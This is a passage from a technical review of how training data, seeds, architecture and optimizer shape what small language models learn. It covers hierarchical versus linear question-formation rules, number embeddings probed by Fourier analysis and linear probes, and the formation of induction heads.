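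Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked at the spread of outcomes more closely, with 80 seeds per configuration and twice as many training steps. Average out-of-distribution accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80% when the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10%, but some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Seeds still clustered at both extremes when 90% or even 100% of the statements were centre-embedded. Changing the mixture changed the odds of each rule, but even the most favourable corpus did not guarantee the hierarchical one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sentences in that corpus may have been too uniform.

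Clusters in accuracy can be an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The loss still formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution. The split also depended on model size. When 90% of the statements were centre-embedded, three-layer models gathered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models reached 100% and some ended at 0%. An average of 70% could mean that all the models apply a rule inconsistently, or that seven in ten follow one rule and the rest follow the other.

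As with refusal rates, comparing single runs can therefore mislead. Suppose one corpus leads to the hierarchical rule in 90% of runs and another in 60%. If a researcher trains one model on each, the two models will follow the same rule 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the corpora will seem to have the same effect. In another 6% of cases, only the model trained on the second corpus will follow the hierarchical rule, so that corpus will seem more likely to lead to it.

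Zhao and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, using a new seed each time, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models with half a billion weights scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Models with 1.5 billion weights did not split at 10%. The training losses of the 80 smaller models formed a single smooth cluster even though their MMLU scores split.

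The MMLU result shows that clusters can appear in larger models trained on natural text. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the runs shared nearly all of their initial weights. The MMLU clusters also differ in whether a model has learned an answer format, whereas the question-formation models differ in which of two working rules they apply.

### Whether a model contains one rule or both

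The evidence for the rule so far comes only from behaviour. A model that scores 100% on the out-of-distribution test might contain only the hierarchical rule, or both rules with the hierarchical one determining its output. Ahuja and colleagues investigated this by pruning, or switching off parts of a trained model and testing what the remaining subnetwork can do. An automatic search chose which of each model's 48 attention heads to switch off and left all the other weights unchanged.

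They first applied this to a model at training step 15,000, when it scored 30% on the out-of-distribution questions. They ran the search with three different goals:

1. Predict the training data well. The search removed about 80% of the heads, and out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 23%.
2. Answer 100 of the out-of-distribution questions correctly. The resulting subnetwork scored 100% on that test.
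3. Predict the training data well but get those 100 questions wrong. This subnetwork scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test and still answered every familiar question correctly, exactly as the linear rule would.

The search found the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both remained for the rest of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule.

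A search that can switch off any combination of heads might create such behaviour by itself. The search failed on networks with random weights, which is evidence against this, but changing the training data is a better control. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000. The search could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even with 128 combinations of search settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, it found no hierarchical subnetwork. This is good evidence that the training text affects which rules a model's weights can carry out, as well as which one the model follows.

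Finding two subnetworks doesn't show that the full model runs two separate programs. A subnetwork shows what some heads can do when the others are off, and models with only one head per layer had neither subnetwork, although they averaged about 70% on the out-of-distribution questions. Two subnetworks may also share most of their parts. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) pruned BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. This is the task on which identically trained models had differed so much on swapped sentences. With half of the components removed, subnetworks of one model stayed within 3 points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary sentences but scored from 4.1% to 50.2% on one type of unfamiliar sentence.

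All of these subnetworks shared nine attention heads, several of which match words that appear in both sentences. When Bhaskar and colleagues ablated three of these heads, accuracy on swapped sentences fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The better behaviour apparently builds on the same heads as the word-overlap shortcut. BERT had already learned from a large natural corpus, so the question-formation models may be organised differently, but this result is a reason not to treat "both rules" as two independent mechanisms.

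In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's internals can show which rule it follows before it is tested on unfamiliar sentences. They trained 79 models to form questions. The models differed essentially only in their random seed, and all scored 100% on familiar questions. In 59 of them, an early attention head consistently attended to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that the hierarchical rule was mostly followed by about 45 of these 59 models and 8 of the other 20.

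The head is a useful clue but probably not the mechanism. When Li and colleagues ablated these heads, average out-of-distribution accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The clue is also ambiguous. In familiar questions the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attended only to the first auxiliary would meet the same definition.

An ablation that has little effect is also inconclusive, since other parts of the model may compensate. In a similar task with brackets, Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar inputs fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar inputs changed substantially, rising in some models and falling in others.

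### From synthetic sentences to ordinary text

The question-formation models have about 20 million weights and a vocabulary of about 70 words. Large language models learn from text that includes sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, adding such sentences to the training data was enough to make the models generalise perfectly, so a large model is unlikely to use the linear rule for English questions. The question-formation result matters for large models only where their corpus supports some other pair of rules equally well.

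The usual score may also overstate how well the small models have learned the hierarchical rule, because it checks only the first word of the question. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also scored complete questions. Their ordinary transformers usually began with the auxiliary that the hierarchical rule requires, but they gave more probability to the complete question formed by the linear rule than to the correct one. A transformer with an added memory for nested structure produced the whole correct question 32% of the time, so architecture also affects which rule a model favors when the training text fits both.

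Experiments on natural text have found a smaller effect. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) filtered English Wikipedia to remove sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 50 million tokens of the filtered text, or on the same amount of text in which these informative sentences made up half. All the models then trained on more of the filtered text. On artificial sentence pairs that test agreement, where guessing scores 50%, the informative sentences raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5%. On pairs from natural text, they raised it from 61.4% to 69.9%. These averages over seeds could hide clusters, but they don't suggest that every model switched from one rule to the other. The filter may have left other clues to sentence structure in the text.

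Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found sharper changes by editing the evidence for a rule. They trained models with 11.5 million weights on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, after replacing "an" with "a" before words that begin with a vowel and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Without edits, the models chose the right article in 96% of test cases. Accuracy fell to 67% when half of the uses of "an" in the training text were replaced, 29% when three quarters were, and 0% when all were. Scores on three unrelated kinds of grammar test stayed within 5 points of the original. Contradicting a rule is a stronger intervention than leaving the text ambiguous, but the results show that one rule can change while others stay the same.

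A rule can also disappear during training without any edit. Li and Sreedhar tested whether a model continues "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". On web text, where "he" is more common overall, one model chose correctly 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500, but its loss showed no sign of the change. On TinyStories, which has many more examples of "she" after a girl's name, all nine runs kept the rule. In those runs, a single attention head in the last layer accounted for most of the preference for "she", and ablating it removed the preference. The models that had lost the rule had no such head. Restoring the rule was much harder than destroying it. Adding supporting examples to the web text, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, did not reliably bring it back.

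Larger models seem less prone to this kind of loss. Among the public Pythia models, the smallest lost the pronoun rule most completely, and the model with 410 million weights didn't lose it.

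## How models represent numbers when their training text is altered

When Li and Sreedhar edited the children's stories, the effect was directly visible in the model's choice between "a" and "an". An edit can also change what a model learns about a word without changing the result of a standard measurement of the model's internals. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers in ordinary web text, trained a model on each version, and examined how the models represented the numbers from 0 to 999. One widely used measurement was almost the same for every version, while another fell from a high score to chance.

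### Two measurements of number embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a learned list of numbers, called its embedding. These models use the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, which gives each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. The model therefore receives 347 as a single symbol, which doesn't show that the number ends in 7 or follows 346. If the embedding reflects either fact, the model learned it from the text around the token.

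The first measurement looks for patterns that repeat as the numbers go up. A Fourier transform splits the sequence of embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1) into waves of different lengths:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Here ν is the frequency of a wave, and its period is T = 1/ν. The power at period T is the squared length of F(1/T). A peak at period 10 means the embeddings have a component that repeats every ten numbers.

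In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in many pretrained models. A model that can tell even numbers from odd ones and recognise last digits would be expected to show these peaks. But Fu and colleagues found them in every system they examined, including non-transformer models and older methods that assign a vector to each word. The peaks also appeared when they replaced each embedding with the number's frequency in the corpus, which involves no model.

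The Fourier transform of raw number frequencies has peaks because people favour round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) studied more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more common than other numbers of similar size. A plot of frequency against n therefore jumps at every multiple of ten, which produces Fourier peaks at period ten and at shorter periods that divide ten evenly. Token frequency was one of the first things the models in the Pythia runs learned. A model that has learned only how common each number is can have these peaks without having learned anything about last digits.

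The second measurement uses a linear probe that predicts n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding. For example, 347 mod 10 is 7. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's κ, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With ten possible remainders mod 10, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a score of 85.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 10 + 0.9 × 85.4, or about 87%.

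### Changing what the text reveals about numbers

The main experiments used transformers with about 300 million weights, trained from scratch on roughly 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Architecture and training settings stayed fixed. Two of the versions changed the text itself:

- Swapped numbers: every word stays in place, but the numbers in each sequence come from other documents, in their original order. "The bus takes 40 minutes and costs 3 dollars" might become "The bus takes 12 minutes and costs 13 dollars". Numbers keep their usual neighbours among other numbers but lose their connection to the words.
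- Resampled numbers: a random draw replaces each number, with the same overall frequencies as in the corpus. Only the frequencies survive.

The other versions left the text unchanged and restricted which tokens the model could attend to. Some divided the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, which amounts to training on very short documents. Others divided it into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers, so that numbers in different segments could not influence each other.

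The Fourier spectra were nearly identical in all versions, with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The probe scores were not:

| Training text | Mod-10 probe score |
|---|---|
| Unedited, 1,024-token context | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| 64-token windows | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 8-token windows | 51.7 |
| 4-token windows | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
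| 2-token windows | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 |
| Resampled numbers | Chance |

The probe identified the last digit 87% of the time after training on the original text, 36% after swapping and about 10% after resampling. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but not for the model to learn last digits.

The model seems to learn last digits from several sources. It scored 45.0 when each segment had one number, so that it could learn only from the words, and 28.8 when numbers were swapped, so that it could learn only from which numbers appear together. Words can carry information about last digits because of how people round. Woodin and colleagues note that a writer may describe 99 people as "nearly 100", which would tie "nearly" to numbers that end in 0. With a 2-token window, the model saw only the single preceding token and still scored 40.6. The benefit of seeing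 other numbers is harder to isolate, because shorter segments also remove some of the surrounding words.

When a corpus contains several sources of the same information, removing one may change little. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studied word embeddings built from English Wikipedia, in which the months form a circle in calendar order. The circle remained even after the researchers deleted all the statistics on how often two months appear together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with particular times of year, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. Swapping numbers did more damage, probably because it cut the link between numbers and all other words at once.

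A linear probe can score low even when the embeddings contain the information it tests for. On the unedited text, the probe scored 85.4 for mod 10 but only 63.5 for mod 5, although a number's last digit determines its remainder mod 5. For mod 5, the probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 into one class, and their embeddings may lie far apart.

### What stayed the same between the models

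Fu and colleagues give no training losses or benchmark scores for the models trained on the altered versions. The page for the 64-token model in Hugging Face's *Convergent Evolution (Data)* collection leaves the evaluation results blank. Fu and colleagues therefore have not shown that the models' behaviour matches, and for some of the models a match is unlikely. A model given one preceding token will predict text much worse than one given a thousand, and when numbers are drawn at random, no model can predict them better than their overall frequencies allow.

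The experiment is good evidence that a corpus can change an internal representation without changing the Fourier spectrum, a surface diagnostic. It does not establish that benchmark scores can also stay the same when the representation changes.

Chance variation is also hard to judge, because Fu and colleagues average the probe scores over three seeds and ten splits of the numbers but do not state how many models they pretrained on each version. Small gaps, such as the one between 53.0 and 51.7, could easily be noise, but the drop from 85.4 to chance almost certainly isn't, especially since probes for other properties gave similar results across the ten Pythia seeds.

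Ordinary differences between corpora don't seem to remove the last-digit information. Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on eight public models, from GPT-2 (124 million weights) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and all scored at least 99.4 for mod 10. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, describe number representations as almost perfectly universal, with equivalent wave patterns in different model families. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that at least one model, OLMo 2 32B, deviates from the usual pattern.

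The public models differ more on remainders that have little to do with decimal notation. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 for mod 7, while the other seven models scored close to chance or below it. For mod 3, three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights scored 34.3, 73.7 and 99.8. These models differ in size and training as well as corpus.

### Why a peak does not guarantee a readable remainder

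Fu and colleagues also proved that the size of a peak does not determine the probe score. They grouped the numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T and averaged the embeddings in each class. If Φ is the total power at period T and its harmonics (the shorter waves that fit a whole number of times into T), then Φ/N equals the variance of the class averages around the overall average. The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how widely the embeddings in each class spread around their own average.

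The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide, and a linear probe cannot read the remainder better than chance.
2. For any T, Φ can be as large as one likes while no linear classifier beats guessing by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

A peak is thus necessary but not sufficient for a readable remainder. A one-dimensional embedding of eight numbers shows why. Let e(n) = r + Bm, where r is n mod 2, m is n divided by 2, rounded down, and B is a constant. The embedding grows by B from one pair of numbers to the next.

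| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| e(n) with B = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

At period 2, the wave exp(−πin) is +1 for even n and −1 for odd n, so F is the sum of the even numbers' embeddings minus the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings, all divided by √8. Each odd number's embedding is exactly 1 more than that of the even number before it, whatever B is, so the difference between the sums is −4 in both rows and the power is 16/8 = 2.

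A probe on a one-dimensional embedding is a single threshold. With B = 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.3 and the odd numbers between 1 and 1.3, so a threshold at 0.65 sorts all eight correctly. With B = 1, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the odd numbers at 1, 2, 3 and 4. No threshold sorts more than five of these correctly. For example, a threshold at 0.5 gets all four odd numbers right but only one even number. With 1,000 numbers built the same way, the best threshold would sort only 501 correctly.

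The peak would still be easy to see with B = 1, because the power at period 2 is about 3.4 times the power at the nearest other frequency. The variance between the class averages is 0.25 in both rows, but the variance within a class rises from 0.0125 to 1.25, so the ratio of between-class to within-class variance falls from 20 to 0.2.

The first part of the theorem depends on the kind of probe. Suppose an embedding places four even numbers at −1, −1, −1 and 3 and four odd numbers at 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, so the embedding has no power at period 2, yet a threshold at 0 sorts six of the eight numbers correctly. Logistic regression, the linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, would miss this threshold because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when equally large classes have the same average.

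### Architecture and optimizer

The corpus is only one influence on whether a probe can read the last digit. Fu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and varied the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. They compared the widely used optimizer AdamW with the newer Muon. The architectures included Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the older LSTM, all recurrent models, which read text in order and carry a fixed-size memory forward.

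| Architecture | Mod-10 score with Muon | Mod-10 score with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not tested | Near 0 |

All of these models had the peaks. Changing the optimizer lowered the transformer's probe score by 13.3 points, about as much as cutting its context from 1,024 tokens to 64. Swapping the numbers had a much larger effect, 56.6 points. Training recipes often differ in optimizer as well as corpus, so a moderate gap in probe scores between two public models would be weak evidence about their training text.

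As the theorem allows, the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies, which suggests that its embeddings recorded little about numbers beyond how often each one appeared. A 4-layer version did no better than the 12-layer one. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, raised the mod-10 score to 39 and the mod-2 score to 85.

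### Learning to add

To test whether the difference in embeddings affects later learning, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models trained on the unedited text and on the resampled numbers to do addition. The model trained on the unedited text learned markedly faster with both 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. Pretraining text can therefore affect how quickly a model learns a new skill, even when the Fourier spectra match before fine-tuning.

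The readable last digits may not explain the difference in learning speed, because resampling also destroyed all the other information about numbers in the text, such as which ones are close in size. The comparison includes only the two extremes. Fine-tuning the model trained on text with swapped numbers, or the models trained with restricted context, would have shown whether learning speed follows the probe score.

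Earlier work by Zhou and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the embeddings matter. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy on new problems. The same network trained on addition from random weights was less accurate and showed no sign of the high-frequency number features. A model that started with pretrained embeddings and otherwise random weights reached perfect test accuracy. Pretrained embeddings contain more than periodic patterns, so this result doesn't show which part of them helped.

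A model can also learn periodic number features from arithmetic alone, but this depends on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. In 512,700 + 123,600 = 636,300, for example, each number is split into two three-digit tokens. To produce the last token, the model has to add 700 and 600 and keep only the last three digits, 300. This is addition mod 1,000, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. With both optimizers, these models developed sharp peaks and near-perfect probe scores for mod 2, 5 and 10.

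Training on sums of single-token numbers did not give such consistent results. The training set contained about 500,000 pairs whose sum was at most 999, so the answers never wrapped around and fit arithmetic mod 1,000 and mod 1,111 equally well. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes for remainders stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model from one seed suddenly began to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training. The model from the other seed never fully learned its training examples and did no better than guessing on new ones.

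Two more tests support the wrap-around explanation. On 6-digit addition, a tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit groups produced peaks and recoverable remainders, while one that gives most of the numbers a single token produced neither. When the team wrote the sums in base 15 instead of base 10, the probe could recover remainders mod 3, 5 and 15, but it could recover none in base 16. Fu and colleagues say this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not the product of two numbers greater than 1 that share no common factor.

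### Testing whether a model uses the pattern

A model may not use a number's remainder to produce its answers even when the remainder can be read from its activations, so testing whether it does requires an intervention. Small models trained on modular arithmetic can rely almost entirely on periodic features. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested such models in two ways. Keeping only the average activation and five Fourier components preserved the models' performance. Removing those five components lowered accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points on average.

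Larger models can show similar periodic patterns in their activations but depend on them to very different degrees. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1-8B with Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images. They searched each model's activations for a small set of directions that control the answer to a sum. Patching these directions from one problem into another tends to carry over the first problem's answer. The researchers then ranked the directions by how closely each aligned with the periodic pattern and patched only the top 11.

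In Llama, these 11 directions produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma they produced about 23%, and the 11 remaining directions produced about 7% on their own. Gemma's answers changed reliably only when both groups changed together. The comparison is slightly uneven because the full set had 16 directions in Llama and 22 in Gemma, but a second test gave a similar result. Steering along the periodic pattern made the intended number Llama's top prediction in 52% of cases, but in Gemma the rate stayed near the 5% expected by chance at every layer and position tested.

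The layer where periodic features of the sum appear in Llama is also consistent with their having a role in addition. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), they start to appear around layer 15, where the model brings the two numbers together and begins to compute the answer.

Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their corpus. Fu and colleagues' models would allow a cleaner test, since most of them differ only in the information about numbers available in their training text. But the published experiments on those models include no ablation or patching, so it is still unknown whether the model trained on unedited text uses the last digits that can be decoded with the probe.

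## Induction heads: a mechanism that survives many changes of corpus

Swapping or resampling the numbers in web text changed what a model's embeddings encoded about last digits, but other mechanisms are much harder to change through the corpus. The best-studied example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". Induction heads form in models trained on very different kinds of text, and they are the main evidence against the idea that a different corpus usually produces different mechanisms.

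Two models can run the same algorithm in different attention heads or learn it at different points in training. The corpus clearly affects how quickly induction heads develop, but it affects whether they develop at all only when the text contains very little reliable repetition. The heads that do the copying vary a lot between seeds, and experiments so far do not show that the corpus adds to that variation.

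### How an induction head works

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace the computation on the sequence "a b c a b", which the model should continue with "c". It takes at least two attention heads, in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The activations at "c" now contain the information "preceded by b".
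2. An induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token, the second "b", and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The query matches the key at "c", because that key contains "preceded by b".
3. The induction head copies "c" to the output, which makes "c" more likely as the next token.

The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. Fittschen and colleagues feed the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. A head's score is the average attention it gives, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. They count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, while a head that attends at random scores about 0.008.

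### How much repetition the text needs

Copying helps a model only if its training text repeats itself predictably. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions at which some token A reappears after an earlier "A B". Reliability is the share of those cases in which B follows again. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token text are such reappearances, and the same token as before follows 30 of them, the frequency is 0.1 and the reliability is 0.3.

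Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of a web corpus, imposed 60 combinations of frequency and reliability on it, and trained a two-layer model on each. Induction heads formed only when both quantities were high enough. The fitted boundary, where the strongest head has a predicted score of 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

To reach the boundary, text needs a reliability of about 37% at a frequency of 10%, and about 89% at a frequency of 1%. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30% produced induction heads, while text with a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10% did not, although both contain the same number of complete repeats. This makes sense, because at a reliability of 10%, a head that copies B after every A would be wrong nine times out of ten.

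Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. For example, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in only one of the artificial languages tested, the one that had both word-like categories and a few very common tokens, as natural language does.

The team also trained models on real web text, varying the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. When only 30% of the passages did, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition produced stronger heads but had no clear effect on when they began to form. Long passages of ordinary prose nearly always repeat some pair of words, so few corpora for general language models are likely to have so little repetition.

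The starting point depended mostly on how much text the model processed at each training step. With B sequences in a batch and C tokens in each sequence, the heads begin to form after about

U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates to the weights. The Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. The formula fits 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and adding model size did not improve it. Of these models, 29 learned from a web corpus and the six Pythia models from the Pile. One formula fits both groups, so the choice between these two corpora probably has little effect on timing. But all six Pythia models share one batch size and one context size, so the fit could hide a modest effect of the Pile.

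### Tracing the heads to particular training samples

These experiments changed the statistics of a whole corpus. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which individual samples in a natural corpus build an induction head. They estimated the influence of a training sample z as

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, and f measures how strongly the head raises the correct repeated token. The gradients, ∇, cover only the head's weights, and H describes the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. The result estimates how much f would change if the sample counted slightly more in training.

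The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX markup, code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half the total influence.

To test these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, through the period in which the heads form, keeping the original seeds and data order. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form faster. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples made little difference. The head scores eventually reached similar levels in all versions. In another test, the heads continued to develop even when the team ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of this period.

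The repetitive samples therefore speed up the formation of induction heads, which is good evidence that a corpus can affect when a mechanism forms. But most of the corpus also supports this process, so the effect may be invisible in a fully trained model. The influence estimate is incomplete because it ignores samples that help an induction head indirectly, by strengthening the previous-token heads it depends on.

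The team then used a language model to extract patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generate more text of the same kind. Adding the generated text raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% by the end of the training interval, while loss on Wikipedia text and recall of facts stayed close to those of the unmodified models. For a time, then, models with similar results on these tests differed in the strength of a known mechanism.

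A behavioural test aimed at the mechanism would probably have detected the difference. In the runs with deleted or duplicated samples, Chen and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than over the first 50, which indicates how much the model benefits from earlier text. This benefit rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads.

### The same algorithm in different heads

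In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied a rare case in which a model's corpus was switched partway through pretraining without other changes. The GPT-2-style model, with 124 million weights, trained first on FineWeb and then on OpenWebText, both web corpora. Xu looked for heads that gave the correct token at least 50 times the attention it would get if they spread their attention evenly. The same five heads met this threshold before and after the switch, and how strongly they attended to the correct token hardly changed.

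Xu notes that both corpora consist of English web text, that the second stage lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens, and that the model was already well trained when the corpus changed. A longer second stage, or a move to code or another language, might have had a larger effect. The model's induction heads had appeared by about step 1,000 of the 17,600 steps on FineWeb, and because copying improves predictions on OpenWebText too, further training was unlikely to remove them. The experiment shows that an established circuit can outlast a change of corpus, but not that a model trained on OpenWebText from the start would use the same five heads.

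The heads that matter for a task can differ even between runs on the same corpus, so they would almost certainly differ between corpora. Xu trained a small model six times on children's stories that included a retrieval task, in which the model had to recall a secret code given earlier in the text. It learned the task in all six runs. In one run, retrieval depended mainly on four heads in the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In another run, ablating four heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, though the four first-layer heads mattered in this run too.

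Fittschen and colleagues found a similar lack of overlap for induction heads proper. They trained a model three times on English from the same starting weights, changing the embeddings, the data order and the tokenizer. Twelve heads qualified as induction heads, each in only one run.

Public models also vary in how many heads they rely on for copying. Xu ablated induction heads in three models with about a billion active weights, and in each case removing three or four heads nearly eliminated copying on an artificial test. Two heads accounted for almost the whole effect in OLMo 1B, compared with four in OLMoE and about six in Pythia 1B. Corpus and architecture vary together in this comparison, but Xu lists the same source of training data for OLMo and OLMoE, so the corpus alone is unlikely to explain the number of heads. The measurements are also rough, because the intact models copied correctly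 only 1% to 5% of the time and ablating random heads in Pythia 1B gave unstable results.

Individual heads can even change roles within a single run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens. One of their tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models do this in three steps:

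1. Induction heads and similar heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while other heads lower the probability of "John".

In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step contributed at checkpoints throughout training, and found no large shift in the algorithm after it had formed. Models with up to 2.8 billion weights used broadly the same steps. The team also checked the roles of the heads by intervening on them, so the evidence doesn't rest only on circuit-finding methods, which can disagree about which components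 belong to a circuit.

All the Pythia models were trained on the same corpus, so this study cannot show that the algorithm stays the same when the corpus changes. It does show that heads can change roles even when the corpus doesn't change. Tigges and colleagues also warn that algorithms may not be as stable on harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied the behaviour of a more varied set of models. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. Some were transformers, and others used the Mamba or RWKV architectures, which do not rely on standard attention. As in the repeated Pythia runs, the models learned how common each word is before they learned to use context. Their predictions then followed the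 statistics of word pairs, and later of longer sequences.

These phases came in the same order for both corpora, although Michaelov and colleagues calculated the word statistics separately for each. Two models can therefore go through the same phases while learning different facts about which words go together. The pattern also appears in models without standard attention, so the models probably don't all produce it with the same circuits.

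### Transplanting the circuit

In November 2026, Fittschen and colleagues published the most direct test of how long an early difference lasts. They trained "donor" models with 127 million weights on one of five corpora: English, German, Turkish, English with every word replaced by its part of speech, or an artificial language of matching brackets. They then replaced the embeddings and the output layer with random weights, which removed everything tied to the first vocabulary. Finally, they trained the models on new English text.

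After 10 million words, starting from the best English donor had lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 45% relative to entirely random starting weights. The reduction was 37% for Turkish, 35% for German, 20% for parts of speech and 11% for brackets. Most of the early gain therefore didn't require any knowledge of English.

The donors trained on English and on parts of speech contained induction heads, and the models built from them kept using these heads in nearly the same positions. The bracket donor had none. Copying probably never developed there because the brackets open in random order, so what followed a bracket earlier is a poor guide to what will follow it next. When training continued on English, this donor formed induction heads no earlier than a model that started from random weights. An unusual corpus can therefore prevent induction heads from forming, but later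 training on ordinary text still produces them.

The team tested whether the circuit caused the English donor's head start by copying parts of the donor into a model with random weights and training that model on 30 million words. The circuit consisted of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the whole first layer.

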